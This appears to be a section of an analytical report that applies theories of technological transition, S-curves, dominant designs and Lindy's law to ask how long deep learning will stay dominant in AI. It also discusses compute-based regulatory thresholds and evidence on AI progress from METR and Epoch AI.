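A niche is a protected space where people develop a technology that isn't yet good enough to sell widely. The protection may come from a subsidy, a military buyer or enthusiasts who don't mind its faults. The regime is the established system: the main technology, the firms that sell it, the people who use it and the rules they all follow. The landscape is the outside world that affects both, through slow trends such as urbanisation and shocks such as wars. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, group these trends and shocks together because people in niches and regimes can't influence them in the short run.

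*The Multi-level Perspective on Sustainability Transitions* (Wesche and Hendriks, 2026) illustrates the levels with German electricity. A 1990 law created a niche for wind power by making utilities buy renewable electricity at 90% of the retail price. The utilities, which were part of the regime, lobbied against the payments and kept investing in coal and gas. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were landscape shocks that turned Germans against nuclear power, one of the regime's main technologies. Renewables grew from 3.6% of German electricity in 1990 to 44.6% in 2022.

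Wind and solar power succeeded partly because they became cheap. The average cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by 85% worldwide between 2010 and 2020. But Germans were installing wind turbines and solar panels long before then, because the law made it profitable. The multi-level perspective, which looks beyond the product itself, helps to explain why people buy a technology before it can compete, and why its opportunity to spread may come from unrelated events.

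### Four pathways

Geels and Schot distinguish four ways in which a regime can change. Which one occurs depends on how strong the outside pressure is, whether a new technology is ready when the pressure arrives, and whether that technology competes with the regime or can be added to it.

| Pathway | Outside pressure | New technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate | Not ready | Incumbents change direction and survive |
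| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden and from several sides | Not ready | Incumbents lose faith, and several newcomers compete until one wins |
| Technological substitution | Strong | Ready, and a competitor | The newcomer replaces the old technology |
| Reconfiguration | Helps change along | Useful as an addition | Incumbents adopt new parts until the whole system works differently |

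Dutch cities went through a transformation when they replaced cesspools with sewers. In the 1850s doctors linked filth to disease, but city governments wanted to keep taxes low and answered to the roughly 15% of people who could vote. Crowded slums, the germ theory of disease and a wider electorate gradually changed the governments' minds. The Hague built sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914, and the same city governments stayed in charge.

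Geels and Schot's example of de-alignment is horse-drawn transport in American cities. Cities grew too large for horses, hygiene campaigners objected to the manure, and even the horse-tram companies complained about the cost. Bicycles, electric trams and three kinds of car competed to replace horses. Electric trams went from 16% of street railways in 1890 to 97% in 1902, before cars began to draw passengers away in the 1920s. Geels and Schot admit that the trams' rapid success doesn't fit the de-alignment pathway neatly.

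The shift from sailing ships to steamships is an example of technological substitution. From 1838 the British government subsidised steamers to carry mail, which gave builders a market while steamships were still expensive. Mass emigration to America then increased demand for passenger ships, and in 1869 the Suez Canal opened a shorter route to Asia that sailing ships couldn't use.

American factories changed by reconfiguration. Owners first used electric motors for small jobs such as driving fans. Motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899 and 25% in 1909. Engineers then realised that machines with their own motors no longer had to stand in line under a shaft turned by a steam engine and could instead follow the order of the work. Ford combined this layout with the assembly line.

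### Laws that count computation

Deep learning's regime includes the AI companies, their chip suppliers and their customers, whose spending and switching costs were discussed earlier. It also includes laws, some of which define the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

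A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. By that rule, the smallest Llama 3 model took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

A successor that needed little compute would fall below both thresholds. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU would be enough, and that GPU performs 10^14 operations a second, a year of training would use about 3 × 10^21 operations. That is roughly 1/3,000 of the European threshold and 1/30,000 of California's.

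The European Commission could still act, because it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, but it would first have to find out that the model existed. California has no such power. A state agency must review SB 53's definitions every year, but changing them would take a new law. A start-up might also fall below the revenue limit.

Established rules usually protect the incumbent technology, but these laws favour a newcomer that uses less compute, though only slightly, because complying with them costs far less than a large training run.

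### Who shelters the alternatives?

Deep learning once depended on a publicly supported niche. In 2004, when neural networks were still out of favour, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton, to study them. The programme didn't have to sell anything, so its members could keep working on an idea with few customers.

Some public money goes to approaches other than deep learning. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ended in 2023, helped pay for large brain-inspired computers in Manchester and Heidelberg. In 2022 DARPA, the American defence research agency, started a programme to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. But public funders also support deep learning. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £42 million on ways to make the hardware for training large AI models at least 1,000 times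 cheaper, which would probably help deep learning last.

Geels and Schot suggest four signs that a niche technology is ready to break through. Its developers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organisations support it, its price and performance have improved and are expected to improve further, and it has more than 5% of the market. No general-purpose rival to deep learning comes close to showing all four.

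But the 5% figure may give little warning in AI. It comes from research on how innovations spread from one adopter to the next, whereas an AI supplier can move millions of users to a new method with a software update, as Google began to do with translation in 2016.

### Which pathway does each pressure favour?

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. When pressure builds slowly like this, Geels and Schot expect incumbents to adjust first, then to adopt new components if that isn't enough. They expect replacement only if the problems keep growing.

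AI companies are still adjusting to energy limits. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart. Google reported in 2025 that the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini app had fallen 33-fold in a year. These adjustments are a form of transformation, and they make deep learning harder to replace. Energy limits would favour substitution only if another method could do similar work with much less power. The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, suggests that such a method is possible, but nobody knows how to build one.

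On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so the votes will probably move data centres elsewhere at first, which again favours transformation. Nationwide limits would raise the price of all computing and strengthen the case for methods that use less of it, but more efficient neural networks would benefit first.

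**Export controls.** The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the most useful of the three pressures for testing Geels and Schot's theory, because it affects one country's developers much more than another's. DeepSeek responded with cheaper transformers rather than a different kind of AI. The theory predicts this, because no alternative was ready. However, Chinese developers could still get some powerful chips, so the pressure may have been too weak to show what a real shortage would do.

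None of these pressures looks strong enough to cause de-alignment. That might take a financial crash, a serious accident and strict limits on large training runs within a short time. The clearest sign of de-alignment would be AI companies cutting deep learning research before they had a replacement. A crash alone could have the opposite effect, like the investment slump discussed earlier, and would also leave less money for alternatives.

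Reconfiguration could end deep learning's dominance without a visible contest. Developers already give language models proof checkers, search procedures and databases. If they keep adding such parts and these do more of the work, the network could eventually become a minor component. Under this report's rule for hybrids, deep learning would then have been replaced, though nobody could say in which year. Wesche and Hendriks report that researchers increasingly regard substitution as the exception and expect reconfiguration when whole systems change.

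### What counts as a regime?

Critics have long complained that the levels have no clear boundaries. Geels and Schot quote an example from Berkhout and colleagues in which a switch from coal to gas is a change of regime if the regime is defined by its fuel, but only a change of input if the regime is the whole electricity system. According to Wesche and Hendriks, Genus and Coles were among those who found it unclear how to apply the term "regime" in research (*Rethinking the multi-level perspective of technological transitions*, 2008).

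*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses "regime" for AI as a whole. On that definition, a successor to deep learning would be a new component of the existing regime.

Geels and Schot reply that researchers should first decide what they are studying and then apply the three levels to it, much as Murmann and Frenken advised for products. They also say that a transition must involve users, policies and culture, so a change that affects only one industry doesn't count. If AI companies replaced deep learning and customers noticed only better answers, that would not be a transition. The theory is therefore better suited to studying how AI changes society than how long one way of building it will last.

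Critics also say the theory exaggerates how often change starts in niches and spreads upward. Geels and Schot accept that some early work on niches had this bias, and they devised the four pathways partly to correct it. Incumbents survive in two of the four. Later research found many established firms moving into new technologies, which supports the correction. For example, the German utility E.ON split in two in 2014 so that one company could concentrate on renewables and networks.

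A more serious weakness is that all of Geels and Schot's examples are successful transitions, as they acknowledge. A fair test would include cases where a niche and a landscape pressure were both present but the regime survived, such as the fuel cell's failure to replace petrol. *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions* (Sorrell, 2017) adds that researchers mostly study one historical case at a time and rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. For example, Geels's history of the electrified factory includes electric trams and public enthusiasm for electricity, but does not show whether either was necessary.

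### Does the theory predict anything for AI?

Geels has defended the multi-level perspective by saying that such frameworks are guides to relevant questions and patterns, not "truth machines". Sorrell thinks this makes it closer to a way of organising material than to an explanatory theory. When a case doesn't fit, researchers tend to add a pathway or borrow another idea, so the framework risks explaining "everything and nothing".

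The pathways imply that as long as outside pressure is moderate and no rival is ready, AI companies will modify deep learning rather than abandon it. This prediction would fail if a leading developer gave up gradient training because of power costs while every alternative was still immature. A fair test would require defining "moderate" and "ready" in advance, but Geels and Schot concede that readiness is "not entirely objective".

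Mathematical models might eventually make such predictions more precise. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) compares niches, regimes and landscapes with the parts of physical systems that change state abruptly, and suggests that the comparison could move the theory "from metaphor to analogy". Even then, predicting when deep learning will be replaced would require measurements of AI's niches and pressures.

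Germany's experience shows that the three levels are little help in judging the size of a change while it is happening. In 1994 the law that protected wind power was already in force, and Chernobyl had turned many Germans against nuclear energy. Yet Angela Merkel, then the environment minister, thought it unlikely that renewables would ever supply more than 4% of the country's electricity.

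## S-curves and judging whether deep learning is near exhaustion

Merkel underestimated renewables when they had only just begun to grow. People who forecast a technology from its past progress often picture an S-curve, on which performance rises slowly, then fast, then levels off as effort accumulates. If deep learning follows such a curve, we could estimate roughly how much improvement is left from its position on the curve.

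### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Richard Foster, the consultant who wrote about the tube makers, thought managers could tell when a technology was near exhaustion. In his account, performance depends on the effort put into a technology, and physics sets a limit. A firm that knows the limit can see how much room for improvement remains and switch before the old technology stalls.

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

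performance = ceiling / (1 + e^(−rate × (time − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the time at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Both curves below have a rate of 1.

| Time | Ceiling 100, midpoint 5 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint 7.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 4.74 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 | 99 | 936 |

At time 2 the curves differ by only 4%, which a small measurement error would hide. Early on, the 1 in the formula hardly matters, and what remains is ordinary exponential growth:

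performance ≈ ceiling × e^(−rate × midpoint) × e^(rate × time)

The data determine the product of the first two terms but not each one, so a curve with a ceiling ten times as high and a midpoint about 2.3 time units later gives almost the same numbers. The only early sign of a ceiling is a fall in the percentage growth rate, and at a tenth of the ceiling that rate is only 10% below its initial value.

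The same problem affects METR's time horizon, the measure of task length described earlier, which is counted in a human expert's working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a logistic curve fits badly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings. METR reasonably fits an exponential instead, but an exponential has no ceiling, so a good fit is not evidence that AI has no ceiling.

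### The limit that kept moving

Foster would get the ceiling from physics rather than from the data. Chipmaking is an unusually good test of this idea. In optical lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. From 1977 on, experts repeatedly predicted that the method was about to reach its limit.

*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson 1994, published as a journal article in 1995) examined why they were wrong. Rebecca Henderson gathered data on every commercial project to develop these machines from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people.

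The experts started from a sound formula:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on things like the quality of the coating. In the late 1970s, experts thought that k was about 1, that the aperture couldn't go much above 0.167 and that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres were impractical. The smallest feature would then be 240 / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nanometres, or 1.44 microns.

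The limit on the aperture came partly from customers. Chipmakers wanted the image to stay sharp over a depth three times the feature size, and a larger lens reduces this depth. The depth is about 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², so their requirement limited the aperture to 0.167. Chipmakers later controlled their processes well enough to accept a depth about equal to the feature size, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Meanwhile, machines with glass lenses replaced older ones with mirrors, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon made much better lenses than experts had thought possible.

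| What changed | Aperture | k | Limit at 240 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 microns |
| Better lenses, and users who could manage with less depth | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 microns |
| Better coatings and process control, in research settings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 microns |

The limit fell sixfold although the formula and the wavelength stayed the same. By 1994 experts had moved it to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Resor describes a later industry roadmap that called for a new technology at 0.10 microns and "didn't last long". Machines that put water between the lens and the wafer eventually printed features of about 0.04 microns in a single exposure. Chipmakers began using extreme ultraviolet light in volume production only around 2019, more than 40 years after the first predictions.

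Optical lithography's progress also raised the standard its rivals had to meet. The designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 such a machine had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to the industry site SemiWiki, that effort was based mostly on the false assumption that optical machines could never get below 0.25 microns. The engineer Fabian Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it, although a single industry is weak evidence for such a precise figure.

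Henderson also points out that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained the change neatly with the formula above, and nobody would have noticed how many assumptions it contained.

Claims about deep learning's ceiling contain similar assumptions. Someone estimating in 2020 what a language model could ever do might have assumed that it would answer immediately and without tools. Since then, developers have let models reason at length, run code and check their work, and some apparent limits of the network turned out to come from how people used it.

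### Disk drives and fourteen other technologies

Christensen tested S-curves on disk drives in 1992, before developing the theory of disruption. IBM moved early from read-write heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, to newer thin-film heads. Fujitsu and Hitachi kept working on ferrite heads and packed data far more densely with them than IBM had. The same technology had therefore levelled off at different densities in different companies. Christensen suggested that predicting a plateau may cause one, because a firm that expects it stops investing. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage from doing so.

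The companion article, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had an advantage in new architectures but not in new components.

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tracked 14 technologies used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Few of them followed a single S-curve. Most went through long periods with no improvement and then improved suddenly. A manager who assumed the first plateau was a technology's limit would often have abandoned it just before it improved again.

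Some of these steps may come from how Sood and Tellis measured performance. They tracked the best product on sale by one main measure, such as a printer's resolution, and products arrive one at a time even if the research behind them is steady. But a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), also found no universal curve. It compared nine models on 25 technologies and found that Moore's law didn't hold for every technology even within a single market. The paper's own model assumes that performance stays flat for a time and then jumps.

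### The measure decides the answer

Whether AI appears to be slowing depends heavily on the measure. A test scored from 0 to 100% must level off, however fast the models improve. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of results that are at least as good as a professional's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If the score followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, another year at the same rate would take it to about 95%, and a third year to 99.8%. The yearly gains would be 39, 54 and 5 points, so someone who looked only at the third year might think that AI had stalled.

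Faulty questions can further lower the highest score a model can reach on a test. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, had lost its value, partly because the grading rejected correct solutions to many of the problems OpenAI audited.

Loss follows the power law described earlier, so on a graph with linear axes it always seems to be running into diminishing returns, even when the trend hasn't changed.

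Time horizons have no upper limit, and their growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, which means it was doubling roughly every 110 days.

But the difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy stretch in about 2023 and 2024, so some of the progress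 in those years was probably less impressive than it looked. Later progress has been on the harder part of the scale.

The longest tasks are also the least reliable part of the measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

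METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

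*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. These gaps are a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a description of ordinary work, but they aren't evidence of a ceiling, because the internal figures are rising too.

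Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold during 2026. Fortune reported in November that growth at Anthropic, which had driven much of the increase, slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, which would still be about 4.7-fold if sustained for a year. Revenue can rise without models improving, because customers find uses for abilities that models already had, so it may keep growing long after the technology has levelled off.

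### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which avoids the ceiling of any one test. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several shapes for such trends, including a straight line, a line with a bend and an exponential. Some of these shapes can only bend upwards, so fitting them can show acceleration but not an approaching ceiling.

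The most detailed recent evidence is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

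The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

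It also matters whether Anthropic made one large jump or is now on a steeper path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a steeper path more likely.

These findings are evidence against the idea that deep learning has already levelled off, but they reveal much less about how far away the ceiling is. Progress on a logistic curve is fastest at the midpoint, when half of the total improvement has already happened, so a technology can improve rapidly both early in its life and in the middle of it.

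### Exhaustion or a stack of improvements?

Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", makes the case for exhaustion in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that adding compute has become a less reliable way to improve models. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Scaling laws also predict loss much better than they predict a model's abilities.

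The 2020 scaling law also implies that each further 11% cut in loss costs ten times as much as the last, unless chips or methods improve. After a $100 million training run, the next 11% cut would take a $1 billion run, and the one after that a $10 billion run.

This is a good argument against relying on size alone. But Aya and BLOOM are both transformers trained by gradient descent, so the comparison also shows how much developers have improved deep learning without making models bigger. Hooker's evidence suggests that increasing size is becoming a weaker source of improvement, and other sources may replace it.

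Several S-curves added together can look like steady growth. Suppose a technology has three sources of improvement, with ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 and midpoints at times 3, 6 and 9. Total performance is about 12 at time 3, 107 at time 6 and 605 at time 9, even though the first source is nearly used up by time 6. Without a fourth source, total performance reaches only about 1,060 at time 12.

AI developers have added new sources of progress in roughly this way. They scaled up pretraining, then balanced model size against data, then turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Each time, progress continued after the earlier source had become expensive. This record makes another source more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

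Most of the progress may also have come from fewer sources than this list suggests. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in published research accounted for less than a further tenfold gain.

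Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If a new design were no better than the old one in a small run, but its advantage grew 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 17 times as efficient in a run a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments and added published estimates to account for a 6,930-fold gain, mostly from the switch to transformers.

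The total is uncertain because the extrapolation goes far beyond the models that were trained. If it is roughly right, though, progress in algorithms has been more like the jumps that Sood and Tellis found than a steady flow of small advances. Algorithms and compute would also be hard to separate, because companies that stopped building larger models would lose some of the gains from better algorithms too.

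### A slower method or a smaller budget?

Foster plotted performance against effort, but most graphs of AI progress plot it against time, so it is easy to confuse a method that is nearing its limit with a budget that has stopped growing. In the made-up example below, a model's score rises by a fixed number of points each time compute doubles.

| | Growth in compute | Gain per doubling | Gain per year |
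|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4-fold a year | 5 points | 10 points |
| Slower input | 2-fold a year | 5 points | 5 points |
| Slower method | 4-fold a year | 2.5 points | 5 points |

The last two rows look identical on a graph against time, but only the last is a sign that the method is nearing exhaustion. The shortage of human text discussed earlier would also count as a slowdown in inputs.

The reverse mistake is to credit the method with an improvement that came from a temporary rise in input. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because one such rise would end. Developers had been moving compute into reinforcement learning from a very low starting point. If reinforcement learning's share of a fixed compute budget rises from 1% to 50%, it gets 50 times as much compute, but after that its share can at most double.

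*Over eight months of progress in two* raises a similar possibility about Claude Mythos, speculating that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train it. That would be close to the long-term trend for the largest training runs, but it could still be unusually high for Anthropic. If so, the jump might not last.

So far, the evidence from Anthropic doesn't fit either version of this story very well. Reinforcement learning and other later training stages had already begun to use as much compute as pretraining, as Genewein and colleagues reported, so the easy gains from moving compute to them should have been shrinking. Yet METR found faster progress up to October 2026, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason.

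METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that this help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. But research labour is an input too, so progress could be speeding up because AI systems supply far more hours of research, even if deep learning yields no more per hour than before. The extra labour would also bring developers to the ceiling sooner, if there is one.

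To show that deep learning itself is nearing exhaustion, one would need to see gains per unit of compute and research labour shrink over several generations of models, on tasks that are still far from a perfect score. This would have to happen at more than one company, since the disk drive makers Christensen studied reached different plateaus with the same technology. A fall in AI investment would make exhaustion harder to judge, because it would slow progress even if the method were as productive as ever.

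## How well these theories predict in advance

An S-curve can fit a technology's past closely, but experts who reasoned from known limits were wrong for decades about how far optical lithography could improve. Researchers have tested the other theories less often by predicting outcomes in advance, because they mostly developed them from cases whose outcomes they already knew.

### Finding a match afterwards

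Anderson and Tushman thought nobody could recognise a dominant design until it had won. According to Murmann and Frenken, Utterback and Suarez disagreed in 1993. But Utterback may have had doubts, since Masuda and Haruyama (2024) cite his 1994 book for the view that people can probably recognise a dominant design only in retrospect.

Researchers can easily make a past case fit the theory because they have so many choices. Murmann and Frenken list six ways in which studies of dominant designs differ, including how they define one, which part of the product they examine and what order of events they expect. One study of video recorders found the dominant design in the rotating scanner that reads the tape, and a later one found it in the VHS tape format. Dates also vary. In Utterback's account, the pattern set by the DC-3 lasted until the jets of the 1950s. Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter,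 who studied aircraft more broadly, found a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942.

Suppose a researcher can choose among three definitions, three levels of detail and two periods. That makes 18 combinations. If each had a 20% chance of fitting the theory by luck, and the combinations were independent, the chance that at least one would fit is:

1 − 0.8^18 ≈ 98%

Real combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a single well-fitting case is still weak evidence.

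### Attempts at prediction

Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2006), in *The emergence of dominant designs*, tried to predict whether and when a dominant design would appear. They studied 63 kinds of office products and consumer durables, such as fax machines and photocopiers. According to Masuda and Haruyama, only 30 of these acquired a dominant design, after an average of 6.5 years.

Many statistical models of waiting times assume that the event will happen eventually. Srinivasan and colleagues used one that allows some products never to settle:

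chance of a dominant design by year t = chance that one ever emerges × share of those that emerge by year t

In their sample, the chance that one ever emerged was about 48%. Masuda and Haruyama estimate that 90% of the designs that emerged did so within about 13 years. The chance of getting one within 13 years is therefore about 43%, and a product that still has none by then has only about an 8% chance of ever getting one. (Some of the 33 unsettled products may have settled after the study ended, which would make these figures too low.)

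Dominant designs were more likely where inventors couldn't easily stop others from copying their work, where companies spent heavily on research and where the product was not very radical. They were also more likely where network effects were weak, which is awkward for the theory because strong network effects are a standard explanation for why a single design wins.

The model predicts when a dominant design will arrive, not when something will replace it, so even accurate predictions from it would not show how long deep learning will last.

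Suarez (2004) offered a broader framework of eight factors that influence battles between designs. Four concern the firm: the quality of its technology, its credibility and other assets, its existing users, and its strategy. The other four are regulation, network effects and switching costs, legal protection for inventions, and the structure of the technical field. Van de Kaa et al. (2014) cite this framework among others, but say it is unclear which factors are key to winning and how they relate to one another. Without weights for the factors, an analyst can explain any outcome afterwards by picking the factors that fit it.

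*Battle on the Wrong Field* uses a fairer sample, which includes the losers. It covers 134 technologies in 31 information technology contests between 1979 and 2007. In contests between platforms, which are products that other firms build on, start-ups' technologies were more likely to drop out than those of established firms entering from other businesses, but only before a dominant design emerged. Other contests showed no such difference. A random guess among four technologies picks the winner a quarter of the time, so even a modest predictor would be useful.

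Masuda and Haruyama claim to show that the timing of a dominant design can be forecast. They counted Japanese projector patents, separating product inventions from process inventions, and treated the crossing of the two curves as a sign that a dominant design was coming. The curves crossed in 2007–08. Masuda and Haruyama allowed five to six years for a patent to become a product, which gave a date of about 2013. The features of 344 business projectors also suggested that a dominant design had emerged around then.

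But Masuda and Haruyama chose projectors because the industry was mature enough to have a dominant design already, so this was not a forecast. The estimated date also depended heavily on the choice of lag. Earlier studies of durable goods had found an average of about two and a half years between patent and product, which would have given a date of about 2010. Masuda and Haruyama used a longer lag because they thought projectors developed slowly, which they inferred partly from how long the dominant design had taken to emerge.

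A proper test would fix the method, the lag and the thresholds before anyone knew the outcome. Cowan and Hulten's 1996 list of ways to escape from petrol came before the outcome, but it was broad enough to fit almost any revival of the electric car. Christensen's theory of disruption did poorly even on his own examples.

### The rivals nobody writes about

Historians write about the transistor and the turbojet because they succeeded. Suppose 5 of 100 promising rivals to established technologies succeed. If historians write about all 5 successes but only one in ten of the failures, readers will see 5 successes and 9 or 10 failures. They might conclude that about a third of promising rivals succeed, when the true figure is 5%.

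Stories of lock-in have a similar bias. QWERTY is famous because it has lasted so long, and few people write about standards that users dropped easily.

A fair reference class would start from a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known. For instance, a researcher could take the engineering handbooks of 1950 and 1980, note the leading technology for each use, and follow every one of them to the present. The researcher would define replacement in advance, perhaps as a change of operational principle, and would count technologies that are still in use as well as those that have gone. If 50 technologies provided 1,000 years of observation between them and 20 replacements, the rate would be 2% a year. A technology would then have about an 82% chance of lasting another ten years. (These numbers are invented.)

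Trade journals could supply a similar list of rivals, because they show which ones experts considered promising at the time. The list would include technologies such as fuel cells and superconducting switches, which a history of successful replacements leaves out.

Earlier AI methods may be a closer comparison than engines or ships. One family of statistical methods led speech recognition from the 1980s until about 2011, and Google's statistical translation system lasted from 2006 until neural networks began replacing it in 2016. These lifetimes of 10 to 30 years are shorter than those of the petrol engine or CMOS. But deep learning replaced both AI methods, so the two cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

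### A forecast without a theory

It is possible to forecast a technology's remaining life from its age alone. Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen popular with comedians, gives a technology of age T this chance of lasting a further t years:

T / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the technology's life. There is then a 50% chance that at least half of its life is over, in which case it has at most T years left. There is a 25% chance that at least three quarters is over, in which case it has at most T/3 years left.

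Scott Alexander applied this to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, which made them 16 and nine years old when he wrote. The median wait for an advance as large as the transformer is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.

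The table applies the same formula to replacement.

| Replaced within | Transformer (age 9) | Deep learning (age 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |

Alexander's question is slightly different, because a large advance doesn't have to replace anything. The transformer was a large advance, and it made deep learning more dominant. The chance that something replaces deep learning within five years should therefore be lower than the chance of an equally important advance.

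The answer also depends on the starting date. Alexander's list dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, to 1967. If deep learning began then, it is 59 years old and has a 14% chance of being replaced within ten years. If it began with AlexNet in 2012, it is 14 years old and the chance is 42%. The later date fits the question better, because layered networks weren't the leading way to build AI in 1967.

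Today may not be a random moment in deep learning's lifespan either. People ask how long deep learning will last because AI is improving quickly and attracting enormous investment, and they may be more likely to ask this about a technology at some stages of its life than at others.

Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. If discoveries depend on research effort, and effort doubles every three years, the next three years will see about as much research as all the years so far. Lindy's law measured in effort then gives a median wait of 3 years instead of 16. But new ideas may be getting harder to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

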